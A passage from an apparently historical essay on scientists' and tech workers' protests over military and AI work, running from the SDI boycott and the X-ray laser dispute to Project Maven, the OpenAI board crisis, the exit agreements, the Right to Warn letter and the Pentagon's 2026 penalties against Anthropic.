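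Other evidence supports SDI's managers, although they had an obvious interest in sounding unworried. The pledge was strongest among physicists, and SDI also needed engineers. At Cornell, where the campaign began, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the department's faculty had some interest in SDI contracts. By fiscal 1988 Ionson's office had $108 million, enough for about 550 contracts and 2,200 researchers, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO*. Universities held about half of those contracts. The office's budget was only 3% of SDI's, so even a complete university boycott of the office would not have affected most of the programme.

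Although SDI drew many applicants, their quality may have suffered, because more than half the faculty in the best physics departments had ruled themselves out. But there is no good evidence that a shortage of physicists stalled any SDI project. Some researchers who took the money saw it as a way to pay for work they wanted to do anyway. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell electrical engineer who used it to grow semiconductor crystals. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, objected that Congress would read every application as an endorsement, whatever the applicant privately believed.

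The pledge also went further than most physicists wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that those interviewed considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Jack Ruina of MIT, though deeply worried about SDI's goals, warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* against pressing colleagues to turn down research.

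Professors could sign the pledge and keep their jobs, though some expected to lose research money. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories usually had little control over who paid for their work, so for some of them signing might have meant promising to resign. The laboratory scientists instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for more than two decades, was one of its sponsors. Fisher reports in *Feedback* that 2,100 scientists and engineers from 81 laboratories eventually signed the letter.

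### Parnas and the software

In May 1985, SDI's managers invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join an advisory panel. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that the panel's nine members were each paid $1,000 a day to advise on the computers that would run a missile defence. Parnas resigned on 28 June. He had worked on military software for years and said he did not object to weapons research in general.

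With his resignation, Parnas submitted eight short essays, later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He explained that most traditional engineering deals with continuous systems, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If such a system works at two nearby settings, an engineer can usually trust it in between. But a program can be in too many different states for anyone to test them all, and a tiny change can move it from a state that works to one that fails. Computer hardware has many states too, but it consists of small circuits repeated many times, so engineers can test one circuit thoroughly and copy it.

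Programmers find and fix errors by testing software in realistic conditions and letting people use it. Parnas mentioned debugging notes written on the walls of army trucks in Vietnam. SDI's software could not be tested realistically beforehand, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Its designers would have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, and an attacker could change them on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy an unpredictable part of the computer network.

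He argued that nobody could ever have enough confidence in the software for the United States to safely treat nuclear weapons as obsolete, though he did not claim that the software would certainly fail. His argument is strong against Reagan's original goal but weaker against a partial defence, which might discourage an attack even if it let many missiles through. By 1986 an SDI official was calling it a "misconception" that the programme aimed at a perfect defence.

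Other panel members thought Parnas had been too hasty. They told reporters that the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. In its report that December, the panel rejected Parnas's conclusion, finding that adequate software was feasible if SDI chose a loosely connected design whose parts could fight independently. But it accepted that software had to shape the whole system, and criticised contractors' proposed designs for treating it as an afterthought.

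Parnas gave up a well-paid part-time role and kept his professorship. His argument relied on no secret information, so he could publish all of it, which the government's hydrogen bomb advisers could not do in 1949. He repeated it to a congressional committee in December. His letter and essays had already reached the White House by September. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985) lists them in the files of Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff.

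The Pentagon could still threaten critics' research grants. Its head of research, Donald Hicks, was particularly annoyed by computer scientists who took its money while doubting SDI's software. "They're free to keep their mouths shut", he told *Science* magazine in 1986, adding that he was "also free not to give the money". The threat mattered because the Pentagon controlled about three-quarters of federal research and development spending.

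Senator William Proxmire demanded Hicks's resignation, and Sidney Drell, president of the American Physical Society, called the suggestion of a loyalty test for basic research "chilling". Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* reports that Hicks then said he had expressed a personal opinion and that the department applied no political tests. He soon announced plans to leave, though he had also just lost a dispute within the Pentagon over his responsibilities.

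### Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff ran weapons design at Livermore, which the University of California managed for the Department of Energy, and was responsible for one of SDI's best-known projects, the X-ray laser. The laser was meant to use the energy of a nuclear bomb set off in space to fire X-ray beams at missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed the device. Woodruff did not oppose SDI, but he objected to what Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood were telling the government about the laser.

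The most detailed account is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction saying that the agreement was only qualitative, that basic questions about the physics remained and that engineering could not yet begin. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

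A year later Teller wrote to the arms control negotiator Paul Nitze about a much brighter laser called Super-Excalibur. He said a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its view. Super-Excalibur was then mostly theoretical and had not undergone a nuclear test. In a second draft letter, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel stopped this letter too, saying he objected to its requests for money and that Woodruff should make his case in person.

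Woodruff talked to Nitze for about two hours in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. He never got to give his view to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. He also could not arrange a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA, after Wood briefed Casey that April. Batzel had therefore not silenced Woodruff completely, but most of Woodruff's corrections were not on paper, so other officials could not read them later as they could Teller's claims.

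Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 but stayed at the laboratory. He felt that remaining in the post would lend his technical reputation to Teller's and Wood's claims. Batzel said publicly that the move had nothing to do with a recent *Science* report of problems with the laser tests. In April 1987 Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California, saying he had been "constructively demoted". *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that he accused Batzel of making defamatory statements about him, downgrading him to an entry-level analyst and ordering that he get no visible assignments. He used the university's procedure because civil service protections did not cover him as a contractor's employee.

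The grievance achieved little for six months. Then someone anonymously sent a copy to a group of scientists who opposed SDI, and they released it to the press in October. Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate", but it helped him. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* that within weeks he had met members of Congress, the General Accounting Office had opened an inquiry, and the university had promised him a job of "suitable" status. By the following summer he was leading the laboratory's work on checking Soviet compliance with arms treaties.

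No outside body confirmed that Batzel had retaliated, and the congressional auditors did not examine the grievance. The university's promise to reinstate Woodruff suggests that it found his treatment hard to defend, at least in public. An internal memo released with the grievance discussed how to handle it so that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

The auditors gave Woodruff less support than he had hoped for. They found that the laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of the ones he criticised. In January 1984 he had told Keyworth that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore scientists disagreed about how accurate Teller and Wood had been.

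However, the auditors compared claims with the laboratory's official statements and did not try to judge whether anyone's claims were true. They also did not look for official statements matching Teller's most extravagant claim, about the desk-sized weapon. Batzel had told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, agreed with Woodruff that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. Woodruff was probably right about the main technical dispute, though he had sometimes sounded as optimistic as Teller.

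The Department of Energy's own inquiry had already found no fault with Batzel. Its two investigators were a former director of Livermore and the president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory. In July 1988 the Energy Secretary, John Herrington, told reporters at Livermore that such disputes should be "fought out inside the lab" and that he backed Teller. Woodruff told the Los Angeles Times that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him, and he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable (*Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

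Secrecy made Woodruff's case much harder to argue than Parnas's. When reporters asked which of Teller's statements were wrong, he replied that they would never know because the information was "legitimately classified". Members of Congress could get classified briefings, so they were more useful allies for Woodruff than the press or other physicists.

### What changed SDI

Congress gave SDI much less money than the Pentagon requested. These figures come from Physics Today's *SDI*, published in January 1987.

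| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.00 billion | $1.62 billion | 19% |
| 1986 | $4.01 billion | $3.11 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $5.41 billion | $3.53 billion | 35% |

SDI still more than doubled in size over these years, but the cuts limited what it could attempt. Its managers shelved space-based lasers, concentrated on one type of ground-based laser and scaled back work on electromagnetic guns.

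The boycott cannot have started the cuts, because fiscal 1985 began in October 1984, seven months before the Cornell campaign, but it might have helped deepen them. In May 1986, the same month the organisers announced their 6,500 signatures, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter complaining that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology. Kogut later wrote that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but he was one of its organisers. The senators' complaint was closer to technical critics' arguments than to the pledge's warning that the whole programme was dangerous.

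Scientists inside the programme also supplied Congress with some of its evidence. Aides to Proxmire and two other Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI work for a report in 1986. According to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*, the aides found nothing to justify official claims of "amazing" progress and attributed changes in the programme to technical failures, not budget cuts. The interviews probably did more than the pledge to turn scientists' doubts into arguments legislators could use. Congress also had other reasons to cut funding, including the federal deficit and worries about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

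The American Physical Society published the most authoritative technical criticism in April 1987. Its study group, which had access to classified information, concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to judge whether lasers and particle beams would work as missile defences. The Pentagon had to clear the report for release, and members of the group told The Harvard Crimson (*Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*) that officials were holding it up while Congress decided SDI's budget. If so, the Pentagon thought the study could cost it money. But Congress had made all three cuts in the table before the study appeared.

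The study may have had more influence afterwards, when SDI's budget levelled off at roughly $4 billion a year and its managers emphasised interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them. This change came from supporters as well as critics. Some conservative supporters worried that a long research programme would not survive politically and wanted to deploy simpler ground-based defences quickly, a plan Teller endorsed. From 1987 he and Wood also promoted putting thousands of small interceptors in orbit. The X-ray laser programme lost support and ended in 1992, but technical trouble and the shift to non-nuclear weapons explain that at least as well as Woodruff's complaint does.

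The end of the Cold War changed SDI's purpose more than any of the objections had. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against limited or accidental strikes, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In 1993 Les Aspin, the defence secretary, renamed the SDI office and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. Aspin had chaired the House Armed Services Committee in 1987 and was among the legislators due to meet Woodruff when his grievance became public.

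## Staff protest in private AI companies, 2018–2024

The organisers of the SDI boycott asked scientists to turn down military money before taking any. Most Google employees could not refuse in advance, because their company had been working for the Pentagon for five months before they heard about it. In September 2017 Google won an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a programme that used AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal its role by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Questions began to spread on the company's internal message boards in February 2018, and journalists published the story in March.

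### The campaign against Project Maven

In one of the earliest objections, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a feature that keeps one customer's data on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. Google wanted the feature so it could compete for sensitive military contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), the company's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, listened to the engineers and said the feature would be postponed. The air gap was not very difficult to build, so Google could have given the job to someone else. But the nine became heroes to like-minded colleagues, and current and former employees said their refusal helped set off the larger protest.

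Google staff protested against Project Maven in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signers wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked Pichai to pull out of the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". The letter had 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it and eventually more than 4,000, or roughly 5% of full-time staff. At least a dozen people resigned, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

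On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told her staff that the company would let the Maven contract lapse the following March. Gizmodo reported that she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Few of the weapons scientists' objections left evidence this direct, in which the person announcing the decision gave the protest as the reason.

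Google gave up little existing revenue. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked documents showed that executives expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. She later admitted that her information had not always been accurate, and said she had held back a correction because it would have leaked and caused more bad press.

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The petitioners had asked for more. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported.

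Google did lose some business because of its principles. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract. The air gap that the nine engineers refused to build would have helped with the certifications, so their refusal may also have contributed to the decision.

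### What became of Maven and the pledge

The Pentagon continued Maven despite the Google staff protest, which had gathered 4,000 signatures. Shortly before Google's contract ended, Kent Walker, a Google executive, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to The Intercept (2019). The military also kept the algorithms that Google had supplied. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that a different company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work.

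Other contractors were already involved or eager to be. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* found from public records that Amazon and Microsoft had received at least $50 million for work on the project. The data company Palantir, whose Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, built the software that became Maven's main product. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American forces used the software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

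Google's departure may still have slowed Maven for a while. Kraus calls it a major setback. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, arguing that better AI would have recognised them. Nobody can test that claim, and the team member had reason to resent the protest. Maven reached more than 60 sites during 2018, while the protest was at its height, so any delay probably came later and did not last.

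In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google replaced its principles with a version that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was global competition for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. Google had already taken a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract while the old pledge was in force, The Next Web notes, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks despite another staff letter.

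Google's management wrote the pledge that employees had won, published it on the company website, and could withdraw it without anyone else's approval. By contrast, the atomic scientists won civilian control of atomic energy in 1946 through an Act of Congress, which the Army could not change on its own after the scientists returned to their universities.

Google employees also found it harder to organise a second time. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven. Laura Nolan said that the company responded to the protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers generally. Google's methods were gentler than the Army's limits on meetings in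 wartime Chicago, but they would also have made it harder for employees who shared a worry to find one another.

### The Nimbus dismissals

Google's response to protest was much harsher in 2024. On 16 April, employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract, shared with Amazon, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The sit-ins, at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, lasted nearly ten hours, and police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google fired 28 employees the next day, according to *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024).

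Google said the protesters had physically impeded other employees' work and refused several requests to leave. One worker denied this, and employees said some of those fired had been outside the offices. According to a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces private-sector workers' right to organise, Google fired or placed on leave about 50 workers (Associated Press, 2024). Pichai told staff the company was a business and not a place to debate politics. Google kept the contract and denied that its technology was being used lethally in Gaza.

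The firings may not simply reflect a change in Google's attitude, because the two protests differed. The Maven campaigners signed a letter, while some Nimbus protesters occupied offices. Nimbus was worth far more than Maven's initial contract, and Israeli officials had said in 2021 that its terms prevented the companies from ending their services because of a boycott. Staff also disagreed about the Middle East. After the sit-ins, they posted both pro-Palestinian and pro-Israeli views on Google's internal forums, and moderators locked some threads.

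Google had become less tolerant of staff protest before 2024. None of the accounts of the earlier Maven campaign describes a dismissal for signing the letter. But organisers of a staff walkout in late 2018 over sexual harassment said the company had punished them for it, and four other workers alleged that it had fired them partly for opposing its work with the US border agency.

American law protects collective action over working conditions, which do not obviously include what a customer does with the product. The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024) reported the dismissed employees' argument that building software for governments such as Israel's was one of their working conditions. In a similar case at Microsoft, a labour board attorney later found that the protest was not clearly enough connected to the work of two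 organisers, so the company had fired them lawfully, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*.

### Leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic

At OpenAI, some of the most senior objectors left before any public protest. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues, some of whom had built OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that people who had their own should go and carry it out.

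Hirschman wrote mainly about exits that take something away from an organisation, such as a customer's money. Anthropic's founders took their skills away from OpenAI and used them to build another company that trained the same kind of model.

The argument that Anthropic's founders gave safety a stronger voice by leaving OpenAI starts with their new authority. At OpenAI they could only advise on when to release a model, but at Anthropic they decided. They trained the first version of their chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. They set up a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose some of the directors. In September 2023 they published a policy that Anthropic would not train or release more dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within the next eight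 months. Anthropic also gave later objectors at other labs another place to work, which made it easier for them to leave.

The counterargument is that the founders added a competitor to a race they thought was dangerous. Training large models is expensive, so Anthropic needed investors and products, and in 2023 Amazon and Google committed billions of dollars to it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because they had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, holding back Claude delayed very little, and Anthropic's existence sped up the release that started the commercial race.

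Anthropic also took on military work. From November 2024 Palantir offered Claude on classified government networks, and CSIS reports that Claude then supplied the language-model features of Maven's software. In 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which did it considerable harm. The Google petitioners of 2018 would have objected to the work with Palantir, though they would probably have admired the 2026 refusal.

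Amodei and his colleagues might have achieved less by staying at OpenAI. They had already been arguing their case there, and nothing suggests that they were about to win. But the evidence for Anthropic's good influence consists largely of written policies that rival companies adopted voluntarily, and Google's weapons pledge shows that such promises may not last. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic's founding slowed anyone down. In 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the pressure to race.

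### How OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision

In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, published a paper with two colleagues that contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper was damaging, and she later said he had tried to get her removed from the board.

OpenAI's board had unusual powers because it ran a non-profit that controlled the company. Its directors owed their duty to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest.

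Investors started trying to bring Altman back almost at once. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) lists Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global among them. When talks failed on Sunday, the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run their own AI group.

Employees then wrote to the board demanding that all the directors resign and reinstate both men. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter: "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." The employees said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of about 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. They included Ilya Sutskever, the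 chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI believable. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reported that the letter's signers told the board Microsoft had promised jobs to every OpenAI employee. The 700 signers could therefore move together without looking for work or breaking up their teams, so signing carried little risk. Their departure would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Some employees may have been bluffing, since Business Insider later quoted an employee as saying that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft.

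Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. For many employees this was the first chance to turn a large part of their pay into cash, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if Altman stayed out. Thrive was also pressing for his return.

Some people signed because of the share sale, but it is impossible to say how many. Others admired Altman, feared for the company or were angry that the board would not explain itself. Staff could also see who had signed, which made it awkward to hold out. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which Fortune (2023) described as a widely held sentiment at the company. All these motives were reasons to sign, so the board could not divide the staff.

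This protest was much stronger than the Maven petition. About 97% of employees signed, compared with 5% at Google, and within five days they had overturned a decision by the board, the company's highest authority. But they used that power to remove directors who were meant to be able to restrain the company even at its investors' expense. According to the letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, and most employees evidently disagreed.

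A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the crisis was not a straightforward vote against safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so she thought the issues of trust and safety were connected. Whatever the directors' reasons, researchers who wanted to slow OpenAI down could see that most of their colleagues might not back them. Employees paid in shares benefit directly from the company's growth, unlike the Los Alamos physicists, who were on a university payroll.

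### Superalignment and the exit agreements

Over the next few months many of OpenAI's safety researchers left. The company had formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

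Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years and left in early 2024, has written that while there he sometimes dreamt about what he would have done as a nuclear physicist. Like most of the scientists at Los Alamos, he and his colleagues were working on a technology they considered dangerous in the hope of making it turn out well. Unlike Rotblat, those who left could tell people why, at least until they read the restrictions in their exit papers.

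OpenAI broke up the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups. It set up a board committee on safety that included Altman. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work, and in June Sutskever co-founded another AI company. There is no sign that their departures delayed any OpenAI product. The company lost two of the people most able to argue for caution inside it, so their exit weakened voice, as in Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railway.

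The departures drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI was threatening to take back pay people had already earned, whereas Coxon lost only unvested shares when he left Anthropic in 2026.

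Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he believed that refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would make that choice, and those who signed could not warn anyone else. The clause that threatened departing employees' vested equity therefore kept critics quiet without OpenAI having to use it.

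Altman replied the next day. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that made it harder to believe that he had not known. They included incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. OpenAI had given some former employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* presents Altman's apology alongside her findings.

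On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released most former employees from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Six days of bad publicity undid the arrangement. OpenAI could not classify a journalist's documents the way Groves had classified Szilard's petition. It also needed to hire researchers who could choose other labs, and its own staff had reason to worry about the same clause. The concession required little of OpenAI, which could give up the threat without changing how it built AI.

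### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), a letter asking for more freedom to speak out than some of them had just regained. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

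The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, because it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

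1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a way for current and former employees to raise concerns anonymously with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
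4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle was the most demanding. The signers accepted that employees should use the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to stay free to go to the public until then. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explains that confidential information includes internal discussions and facts about safety that would not help a competitor. A company can label almost anything confidential, so a right to speak that excluded all such material would be worth little. He wanted a system that did not depend on trusting the company to handle a complaint by itself.

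Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the signers should have talked about the dangers instead of concentrating on their own legal protection. The letter did not describe any particular system or incident, so readers could not judge how serious the problems were. But it was reasonable for the signers to want protection first, because several still worked at OpenAI, and the company had dropped its threat to former employees' shares less than two weeks before. The Chicago scientists had a similar difficulty in 1945, when the people who knew enough to object had the least freedom to explain why.

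No leading lab publicly adopted all four principles that year. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October it published a policy on raising concerns. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities. Legislators took up parts of the second and fourth principles, and California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks.

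## Government pressure on privately owned AI labs, 2025–2026

The Google and OpenAI staff who protested before 2025 were trying to persuade their managers. At Anthropic in early 2026, the managers themselves refused something the military wanted, and the US government penalised the whole company. The dispute tested whether a private lab can keep limits on how a government customer uses its technology.

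### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

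In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

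The government objected mainly to a company setting the two limits, and less to the limits themselves. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei his concerns were "understandable", but the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department.

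Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, later defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. This is a serious argument, since voters can hold a government, but not Amodei, accountable for what its military does. However, it supports changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, and the government went much further.

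### The penalties

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from the government and its contractors and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

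Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws.

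More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the penalties stood. When the government revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, only he lost his secret work, but the penalties against Anthropic threatened the income of everyone there, including employees who had never thought about autonomous weapons. Such a threat gives colleagues and investors a reason to press an objecting management to give way, though there is no sign that Anthropic's employees or investors did so.

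### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of the two laws. In California, Judge Lin blocked the penalties on 26 March while the case continued, and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had penalised the company without first giving it a hearing.

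The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's evidence was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. He wrote it after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, and the government eventually stopped disputing this. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

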